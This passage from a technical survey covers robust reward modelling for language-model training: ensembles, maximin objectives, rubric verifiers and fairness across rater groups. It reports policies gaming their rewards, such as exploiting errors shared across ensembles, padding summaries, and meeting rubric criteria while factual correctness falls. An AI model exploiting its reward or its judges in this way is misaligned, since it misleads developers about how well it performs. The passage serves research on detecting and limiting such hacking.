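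Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. An added training term fixed that constant by pulling the two rewards in each compared pair towards a sum of zero, which in effect made the compared responses the baseline.

In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, responses selected by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. The mean was usually the best rule for combining the models' scores, or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives.

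The policies still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied twice as much of the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. If all five reward models add a point for a list, their minimum and every mixture of them also rise by a point, so the worst case over the ensemble still favours lists. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

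Some algebra shows how little extra members can help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

the same as for J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

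Choosing the response with the highest average score favours responses that the remaining error overrates. If the error of the average score is normal with variance v, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any error common to all responses to the prompt. With σ at 1, ρ at 0.5 and K at 100, this bound is 3.0 for one judge, 2.4 for five and 2.1 for infinitely many. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes the benefit of averaging to a smaller distance between the proxy and gold rewards on the base model's responses, though shared errors keep that distance above zero.

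Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges to choose among answers to maths problems. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty was reliably better than the mean. This is weak evidence against caution, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so there were few correct answers to find.

Choosing judges from different developers is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, using the average verdict of four models: Qwen itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the judges' average score kept rising.

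### Mixing a best guess with a worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train on a compromise:

λ × (value under a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case value),

where the nominal reward is the developer's best guess and λ is now the weight on it. They give several reasons not to set λ to zero. A pure worst case often leads to mediocre performance everywhere, and it depends on getting the set right, which is difficult for language models. If the nominal reward is close to the truth, performance under it is also useful information.

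Their set comes from one reward model with five output heads on a shared network. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal reward for a response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.4% higher with λ = 0.4 and 2.0% higher with λ = 0.6 than with the nominal reward alone.

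A further experiment suggests that coverage may not be the reason. Yan and colleagues replaced every head's output with random numbers. Performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the minimum of the five, and least with a constant reward, which provides no training signal. The minimum of five independent normal scores has a standard deviation about a third smaller than that of a single score, so it gives a weaker training signal. When the reward is poor, a weaker signal does less damage whether or not the set contains the true objective. The five heads also share all their features, which makes them even more likely than separately trained models to share errors.

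### Too few ratings

When the true objective lies outside the set, the right response depends on why it is there. The easiest cause to fix is a shortage of data. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, the fitted weight on length was 1.5, with a standard error of 1.0. If the true weight is −0.5, increasing the ellipsoid's radius from 1 to 2.4 would bring it into the set. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons would also work, because the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the estimate would move close to −0.5.

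### A missing feature

Neither remedy works if the reward depends on something that the features leave out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where a person values L attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. A constraint forces trade-offs between the attributes. In one example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

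Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two attributes at 6.4. Utility is then 18.8. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, optimising it can raise utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation takes revenue and engagement to 7.1 and the other two to zero, and utility falls to 14.1.

Robust design over the known features does not change this result. A designer who is unsure how to weigh revenue against engagement, and maximises their worst-case weighted average, also ends with 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 each for diversity and well-being. Every reward in the set gives zero weight to diversity and well-being, so each is maximised by giving both up.

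In the general theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it mentions will eventually bring utility down to that level, under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, any change becomes either impossible or harmful if it goes far enough.
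2. At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

The first condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing value or a rising cost. It fails if utility and the constraint are both plain sums, because the system can move resources from one attribute to another forever without reducing utility.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models trained on rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, such as facts that the answer should mention, and a second model, the verifier, marks which criteria a response meets. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using a fairly accurate verifier. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model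 on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight. The trained model met more of these (42.5%, compared with 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content (49.6%, compared with 51.6%). A worst case over the weights would have counted that drop as a loss, so a wider set could have caught some of the damage, though not errors that no criterion covered.

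### Mistaken raters

If raters consistently make the same mistake, more data makes the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. In the earlier example, persuasive tone has a true weight of −0.5 but a fitted weight of +0.5. After 100 comparisons, with a standard error of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.7 and includes the true weight. After 400 comparisons, it narrows to about −0.1 to 1.1, which excludes the true weight.

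Yan and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with experts about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. These figures don't measure how much of the disagreement is systematic. If each annotator errs at random on 30% of comparisons, the majority of a large enough group will usually be right, but adding annotators doesn't help if they all err on the same 30%.

AI judges provide better evidence because researchers can check them one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. Among the criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, they measured the share that the three stronger judges all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so the policy was increasingly learning to exploit the verifier's mistakes. With the more accurate verifier, the share stayed between 15% and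 21%. That verifier made about a seventh as many errors, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. A set of several verifiers could therefore still leave out the true objective.

### Low training error and high regret

Even with correct ratings and complete features, a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when this can happen. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on that distribution is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure error as a fraction of the reward's range, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

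If the data give every possible response positive probability, the distribution is safe for a small enough average error ε. For a single prompt, ε must be below about 0.7 × L × the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and L is 0.1, ε must be below about 7 in 100 million.

For any fixed ε, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and its responses make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then be exactly right about everything else and still give these responses the highest score. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for it. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, a style that is probably very rare in the ratings. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, no distribution is safe, because they cannot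 all have a share of the data above ε.

They prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it two points above everything else. With τ at 0.1, the trained policy gives this response 99.8% of the time, although the mistake adds only a few millionths of a point to the reward model's average error.

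These worst-case results show that such a reward model exists, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

A robust designer could respond by including every reward within ε of the fitted one. This set contains the true reward if the fitted reward's average error is below ε. But for any response rarer than ε in the data, the set also contains a reward that gives that response the lowest possible score. A policy that relies on one such response, however good, therefore has the lowest possible worst-case value.

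### Widening and updating the set

The same problem arises when a designer widens the set to allow for missing features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that may change the unmentioned attributes in any way while it improves the proxy. In the worst case, it gains almost nothing on a mentioned attribute and loses an enormous amount on an unmentioned one. The maximin solution is therefore to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing. Keeping the unmentioned attributes fixed would avoid this, but that is hard to enforce if the designer doesn't know what those attributes are.

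A more useful result assumes that the system never wastes resources and that a person can regularly replace the proxy. The person should choose the attributes for the proxy that add the most utility per unit of the shared resource. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at the start. All four attributes are equally valuable at the margin once they reach 5, so the person should stop there, with a utility of 20. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not resist correction. The person must also monitor diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits.

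Updating a reward model means collecting ratings of the new policy's responses. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, develop a related idea for learned simulators. They look for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world, then improve the simulator where that policy exposes errors. In control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method also doesn't need an uncertainty set specified in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly uses the policy's responses to revise the rubric during training.

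Fresh ratings are a good remedy for a shortage of data, because they add evidence where the new policy needs it. They help with a missing feature only if the raters notice it and the reward model can represent it. They don't correct the raters' mistakes. Dann and colleagues can compare the simulator with the real world, but a developer who collects more ratings from the same people is checking the reward model against the source of the error.

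### Checking coverage without the true reward

An easy first check is to compare the new policy's responses with the rated ones. If half of the new responses are lists but only 8% of the rated ones were, there is little evidence about how good the new lists are. This does not prove that lists are worse, and the check only finds differences that someone thinks to measure.

Fresh ratings allow a stricter test. Suppose every reward model in the set implies that raters will prefer the new answers at least 80% of the time, but they do so in only 60 of 100 comparisons. At 80%, the standard deviation of the count is 4, so the result is five standard deviations below the lowest predicted count of 80. None of the models can be the reward behind the raters' choices. But the test can't detect the raters' own errors.

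Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor substitute for outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any amount h to the true quality of a response and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may have overrated it by 5 points.

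An outside measure of quality can separate these cases, but its own errors cause a similar problem. If the outside measure is too low, all the judges appear to overrate the answer. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge. They calculate each judge's error against each measure, then take the covariance between the two versions. The measures' errors cancel on average in this covariance. In a real maths task with 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, and a tight one would have needed about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended prompts, their two learned measures had a rank correlation of −0.21.

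Developers can also use a judge that played no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge, but the gap stays small if both judges overrate the same answers. Developers can look for missing criteria by asking judges to compare answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

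Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. In their four main training runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' rubric scores peaked. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

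To check whether raters favour confident answers over correct ones, a developer can write pairs of answers in which the worse one has a known factual error and a more confident tone. If raters often choose the worse answer, the set should include rewards with a negative weight on confident tone. This works only for mistakes that the developer suspects and can verify. Fluri and colleagues found an exact test, a list of linear inequalities, for whether a data distribution is safe for training without a penalty. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, and a developer who knew the true reward would not need a reward model.

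## Worst case over raters who disagree

So far, the uncertainty set has contained rival guesses about one true reward. But raters may also disagree because they want different things, and then the set can contain several true rewards. In both cases, the developer chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose reward r₁ scores response A at 1 and B at 0, reward r₂ does the reverse, and the policy gives each response half the time. If r₁ and r₂ are two hypotheses about what everyone wants, the policy's expected reward is 0.5 whichever is true, and optimising the worst case is a form of caution. If they are the known rewards of two groups, each group gets an expected reward of 0.5, and optimising the worst case is a rule of fairness that favours the worst-off group. In economics, the philosopher John Rawls (1974) distinguished the two ideas in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*,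 calling maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertainty "two very different things".

A developer should treat disagreement between raters differently from uncertainty about what raters want. More ratings can rule out one of two hypotheses, but two groups with different preferences will still disagree. To average over hypotheses, the developer has to weight each by how likely it is to be true, whereas the natural weights for groups are their sizes. An assistant that knows which group a user belongs to can give A to one group and B to the other, but this doesn't help when the developer doesn't know what anyone wants.

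### Fitting one reward to mixed ratings

Suppose 80% of raters value response A 1 point above response B, and the other 20% value B 5 points above A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a majority rater picks A 73% of the time and a minority rater picks it 0.7% of the time. A is therefore preferred in 58.6% of all ratings, and a single reward model fitted to them scores A 0.35 points above B. With τ at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 97% of the time.

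The average of the raters' true rewards favours B by 0.2 points. The fitted reward does not reflect this because a minority rater can do no more than choose B every time. Even if their preference for B were infinitely strong, A would still win 58.5% of comparisons. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), learning the average reward from anonymous comparisons is impossible. DPO instead follows the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it would beat the alternatives.

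Cleaning the labels first can remove the minority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) built several versions of one dataset, including one that kept the most common label and one that kept only items on which every rater agreed. In the example, the first method would usually record a win for A, and the second would usually discard the question.

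### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward fails groups with distinctive preferences, and proposed training for the worst-off group instead. Their proof starts from the mixing in the example. Minority raters pick A 0.7% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 58.6%. The difference of 58 points is the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities (72 points) times the majority's share of the ratings (0.8). In general, for two groups, it is

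ε × (1 − η),

where ε is the distance between the groups and η is the share of the group in question. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the worse the fit.

Chakraborty and colleagues then show that different choice probabilities require different reward weights, and that different weights lead to different policies. This gives a lower bound on how much worse a group does than it would under a policy trained for it alone. The bound rises with ε(1 − η) and falls as the KL penalty gets heavier. The published theorem overstates the bound because the proof squares the difference in weights but leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared. The corrected bound is still above zero.

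They call this an impossibility result, but it does not favour maximin over other ways of choosing one policy. If two groups have different best policies, any policy that treats them alike, including the maximin policy, must fall short of the best for at least one of them.

To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes all of that rater's choices most probable.
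2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

Each training step then calculates the policy's average reward under each group's model, picks the group with the lowest average, and takes a PPO step to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. This compares raw rewards with no baseline, so the undetectable constant in each reward model can determine which group counts as worst off.

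The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while the maximin policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so the experiment did not test what happens when one group can gain only at the other's expense.

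The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed groups. In one pair, one group wanted answers that a young schoolchild could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. GPT-4 simulated all the raters. The grouping method sorted 60 training raters correctly within four rounds, though Chakraborty and colleagues had set the number of groups to two in advance.

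The table averages their results over the three pairs. It shows how often GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The ratios give the mix of raters behind each single reward, with the first group in the majority.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
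| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The single reward model gets worse at predicting the smaller group's choices as the mix becomes more uneven. When the schoolchild and PhD groups were mixed 10:1, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for maximin is weaker. Its reward models learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it leads by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With 50 test prompts per pair, chance alone could produce differences this large.

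### When the mix of raters changes

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. The method adds the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. A group's DPO loss measures how badly the policy's implied rewards predict that group's choices, and the method minimises the highest loss of any group. After each comparison, the algorithm increases the weight of the rater's group by an amount that depends on the loss, with a correction for group size. Groups that have been hard to fit therefore have more influence on later updates.

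A group can have a high loss without being badly served. If a group picks its favourite 73% of the time, even a perfect model of its choices has a loss of 0.58. If it picks its favourite 95% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.19. The noisier group can therefore keep attracting weight even when there is nothing left to learn about it, much as the minimax filter protected the case with the least to gain. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would fix this, but the developer would have to estimate that minimum.

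Minimising the highest group loss also protects against a change in who uses the model, because an average over groups can never exceed the highest group loss. Likewise, an average reward can never fall below the lowest group reward. Suppose a policy is worth 0.9 to a group that makes up 80% of users and 0.4 to the other 20%. The average is 0.8. If the second group's share could rise to 40%, the worst average is 0.7, and if it could rise to 100%, the worst average is 0.4. Using the worst case is again a form of caution, here about the mix of users, so a developer who has no view about fairness may still want it.

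Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small language model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. A variant of their method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-performing country, compared with the same training without group weights. They say the method offers little advantage when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. The test used each country's most popular answer as its preferred one, so the method could keep a country from being outweighed by the others but did not protect minorities within it.

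*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the idea to ranking AI models, using votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen groups of votes favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time, typically because English and non-English prompts gave different results. The method chooses a mixture of models that does well in head-to-head votes even if each group's share of the votes changes within a set limit. Raising that limit improved the worst group's win rate on held-out votes and modestly lowered the win rate for the best-served groups.

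### Can the developer identify the groups?

Using maximin as a fairness rule assumes that the developer can identify the groups, that their rewards are on comparable scales, and that the worst-off group's reward should determine the choice.

Anonymous either/or choices are not enough to identify groups of raters. If A beats B half the time, every rater may be undecided, half may always want A and half always B, or all may consider the two equal and guess because the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no amount of such data can distinguish these cases.

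Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement between people can be measured by asking the same rater twice. It is the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater gives different answers. In the 80/20 example, these rates are 49% and 32%. If all raters shared a single reward that made A win 58.6% of comparisons, both would be 49%. The result assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's views, so raters who remember their first answer will make the gap overstate lasting disagreement.

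Offering a "neither" option shows how many raters have no preference. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only combining repeated questions with a "neither" option reliably showed whether to average out noise, personalise the answers or ask for more information.

Repeated questions can measure how much people disagree, but not which people share preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that choices between two responses can contain too little information to separate groups with different preferences, so DPO may need richer feedback. Even with richer feedback, the developer has to decide how finely to divide people, and this choice affects the maximin policy. Splitting a group in two leaves the average over people unchanged, but the lowest group value can only stay the same or fall, because at least one of the new groups does no better than the original.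 With enough splitting, every rater becomes a separate group, and the rater with the most unusual preferences can determine the policy.

### A group's scale measures consistency

Even if the developer has found the groups, the scale of each group's fitted reward under the Bradley-Terry model reflects how consistently the group chooses, not how much it cares. A group that picks B over A 95% of the time gets a fitted difference of about 3 points, whether it cares deeply about the choice or has a trivial preference that is easy to apply.

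The next table shows how this affects the maximin policy for two groups. Group one picks A over B 73% of the time, so A gets 1 point and B gets 0. Group two prefers B and gives A 0 points. Both groups give a refusal 0 points.

| How often group two picks B | Fitted reward of B | How often the maximin policy gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 50% |
| 88% | 2 | 33% |
| 95% | 3 | 25% |
| 99.3% | 5 | 17% |

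If group two answers more consistently, worst-case optimisation gives it its preferred response, B, less often. Its fitted reward for B is larger, so fewer B responses are needed to match group one's reward. If the groups are the same size, maximising the average fitted reward has the opposite effect and always gives B once group two's fitted reward for it exceeds 1. In both cases consistency changes the outcome, even if neither group cares any more or less than before.

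The film-review experiment is an extreme case because the simulated minority always chose the shorter text. Doubling a reward that explains every choice makes those choices more probable, so the data set no upper limit on the scale of the minority's reward. The learned scale therefore depends on details such as when training stops.

Two recent methods deal with scale without measuring how much people care. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons, but notes that alignment datasets do not record this strength directly. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward against past rewards from the same preference group. They report faster training and higher rewards than the standard method. But giving every group a similar scale assumes that a typical difference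 in reward matters equally to all of them.

Raters' choices between gambles would give better evidence of how strong their preferences are. Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, and so must value the prize at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. Similarly, if a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then the value the rater places on B is 70% of the way from C to A. This inference doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption about noise.

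Gambles still do not show whether the distance from C to A matters more to one person than to another. Harsanyi makes that comparison by imagining having another person's circumstances and tastes. He accepts that these comparisons are often considerably wrong, but argues that people make them all the time, for instance when deciding which friend most needs their help.

A developer can also avoid ranking the groups if each group's result is compared with the best that group could get. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this with a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. It measures distortion, which is the average value a group would get from its best fixed mixture of responses, divided by the average value it gets from the policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy gives the group as much value as that mixture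 would. The distortion guarantee covers every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap.

One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learns one mixture for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single learned mixture was worse for the worst-served group than random choice.

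Their guarantee still assumes that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters are equally consistent. With unlimited data, the limit on distortion is 1.08 if raters pick the best possible response over the worst in 73% of comparisons, and 2.07 if they do so in 98%. More consistent choices weaken the guarantee because they show the order of a person's preferences but not how strong those preferences are.

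### Should the worst-off group decide?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify maximin by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. The best-known philosophical case for a rule of this kind comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing their place in it. They have no basis for assigning probabilities to these places and will not gamble with a basic standard of living, so they judge each arrangement by its worst-off position. According to Rawls, they could also justify this choice more easily to others, including their descendants. He also argues on moral grounds that sacrificing one person's interests for the greater gain of others treats that person merely as a means.

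Harsanyi uses the same thought experiment but gives each person an equal chance of ending up in any position. A rational chooser then picks the society with the highest average utility. In Harsanyi's view, equal chances express equal concern for everyone, while maximin amounts to acting as if one were almost certain to be the worst-off person. Everyone else could then complain that the choice gave that person's interests too much weight.

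Harsanyi's main objection is that under maximin a trivial interest of the worst-off person outweighs the most important interests of everyone else. In one example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the cancer patient, because that patient is worse off.

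Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions, not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that the example works equally well for a health service with hundreds of thousands of patients. Even if Rawls is right, his distinction gives little support to applying maximin to a chatbot's individual answers. It leaves more room for using maximin to set general rules for an AI system on which a whole society depends.

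Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not because of a technical error in decision theory. Rawls's model reflects autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's reflects an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. Collecting more ratings would not settle which ideal an AI developer should follow.

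The choice between maximin and averaging matters most for a small group with extreme ratings. Suppose that, compared with a refusal, response A is 1 point better for 99% of users and x points worse for the other 1%. If every user must get the same treatment, maximin over the two groups requires a refusal for any x above zero, even 0.01, which illustrates Harsanyi's objection. Averaging favours response A as long as x is below 99. At x = 50, the average user gains 0.49 points, but one user in a hundred loses 50 times as much as each other user gains.

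With fitted rewards, averaging protects the small group even less. For a fitted loss of 99 points, its members would have to choose A over the refusal only about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, and no realistic number of ratings could establish that. Maximin would give the group a veto because its members hate the response, whereas Rawls's principle protects the least advantaged members of society, and a group can hate a response without being disadvantaged. To apply Rawls's principle, a developer would need to know about people's lives as well as their ratings.

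## Averaging, partial caution and asking again

When the plausible rewards are competing guesses about one true objective, rather than the known wishes of different groups, a designer has alternatives to optimising for the worst case. The designer can average over the rewards, guard against only the worst few, or collect more evidence about which is true.

### The average reward

Suppose the designer gives each plausible reward function R a probability and looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward. For a policy fixed in advance, expected reward is linear in R, so

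E_R [ Σ π(y) R(y) ] = Σ π(y) E_R [ R(y) ].

The right side is the policy's expected reward under the mean reward function. The designer can therefore train on the mean and ignore everything else about the belief. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on R. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one belief about what the designer wants and plans with the mean reward under that belief.

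The mean differs from the fitted reward. In the earlier example, the fitted weights were 1.0 for accuracy and 1.5 for length, with standard errors of 0.2 and 1.0. Suppose the designer believed, before seeing any ratings, that such weights vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shrinkage rule from the sensor example then gives mean weights of 0.86 for accuracy and 0.30 for length. Training on these mean weights favours the more accurate response, even without a penalty for uncertainty, whereas training on the fitted weights favours the longer one.

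Averaging is enough if the designer can justify the probabilities, the rewards share a scale, and no more evidence will arrive before the policy acts. A reward of −100 already counts a hundred times as much as one of −1, so large losses alone are not a reason for extra caution. The proof also holds only if the policy is the same under every R. A policy that can ask a question and act on the answer behaves differently under different rewards, so the designer can no longer use the mean to work out how well it will do.

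### Axioms for the worst case

A designer may have no grounds for preferring one set of probabilities to another. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) showed which preferences lead someone in that position to optimise a worst case.

The argument starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn. No single probability explains this, because red and black in the second urn would both need a chance below one half. The preference makes sense for someone who thinks the chance of black could be anything from, say, 30% to 70%, and who values each bet at its lowest expected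 payout. A bet on the first urn is then worth $50 and a bet on the second $30.

In the general theory, an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world. The theorem has five conditions:

1. Order. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
2. Certainty-independence. If f is better than g, then mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state leaves f better.
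3. Continuity. If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. Monotonicity. If f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g overall.
5. Uncertainty aversion. If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person meets all five conditions if and only if, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over that set. The set is unique if the person prefers at least one act to another.

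The dispute with ordinary expected utility theory is about the second and fifth conditions. The ordinary independence condition applies to mixtures with any act, not just a constant one. In the second urn, betting on black and betting on red are equally good. If a coin toss decides the colour, the bet has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50 instead of $30. The ordinary condition rules out this improvement. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it doesn't account for hedging, and that people find mixtures with a constant act easier to picture.

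The theorem does not show that a designer ought to be cautious, because someone with a single prior also meets all five conditions. For that person, the mixtures in the fifth condition are exactly as good as their parts. The theorem also doesn't specify which priors belong in the set. When the unknown is a reward function, the second condition requires a policy that is worth the same whichever reward is true. Ratings cannot identify such a policy because they don't fix the reward's zero point or scale, so a designer who chooses a baseline is stipulating that it is one.

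Sims makes a more fundamental, Bayesian objection in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*. He calls such methods "appealing shortcut approximations" to decisions based on Savage's axioms, which lead to a single prior, and denies that the methods improve on those decisions. A related worry is that one implausible prior in the set can determine the choice. Suppose a policy gains 1 point over a refusal if reward one is true and loses 9 if reward two is. Its average gain is positive as long as reward two has a probability below 10%. If the designer's priors put that probability at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 11%, the last one alone makes the designer refuse. Harsanyi's objection to maximin is similar, in that one person's trivial interest could decide the matter.

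*Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an econometrics paper, points out that this deciding prior may fit the data very poorly. It proposes varying only the part of the prior that data cannot revise. In training from ratings, that part would include the weights on features that never differ between the compared responses. The designer would take the worst case over those weights and use ordinary Bayesian updating for the others.

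### The worst few per cent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise between the mean and the minimum. They maximise

λ × (average value over all plausible rewards) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst few per cent).

The second average is conditional value at risk, a standard measure of financial risk. Suppose the designer draws 100 reward functions from the belief. Response A scores 2 under 97 of them and −10 under the other three, and response B scores 1 under all of them.

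| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.64 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 50 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5 | −5.2 | 1 |
| Minimum | −10 | 1 |

A designer who combines the mean with the worst 5% chooses A only if λ is above 0.91.

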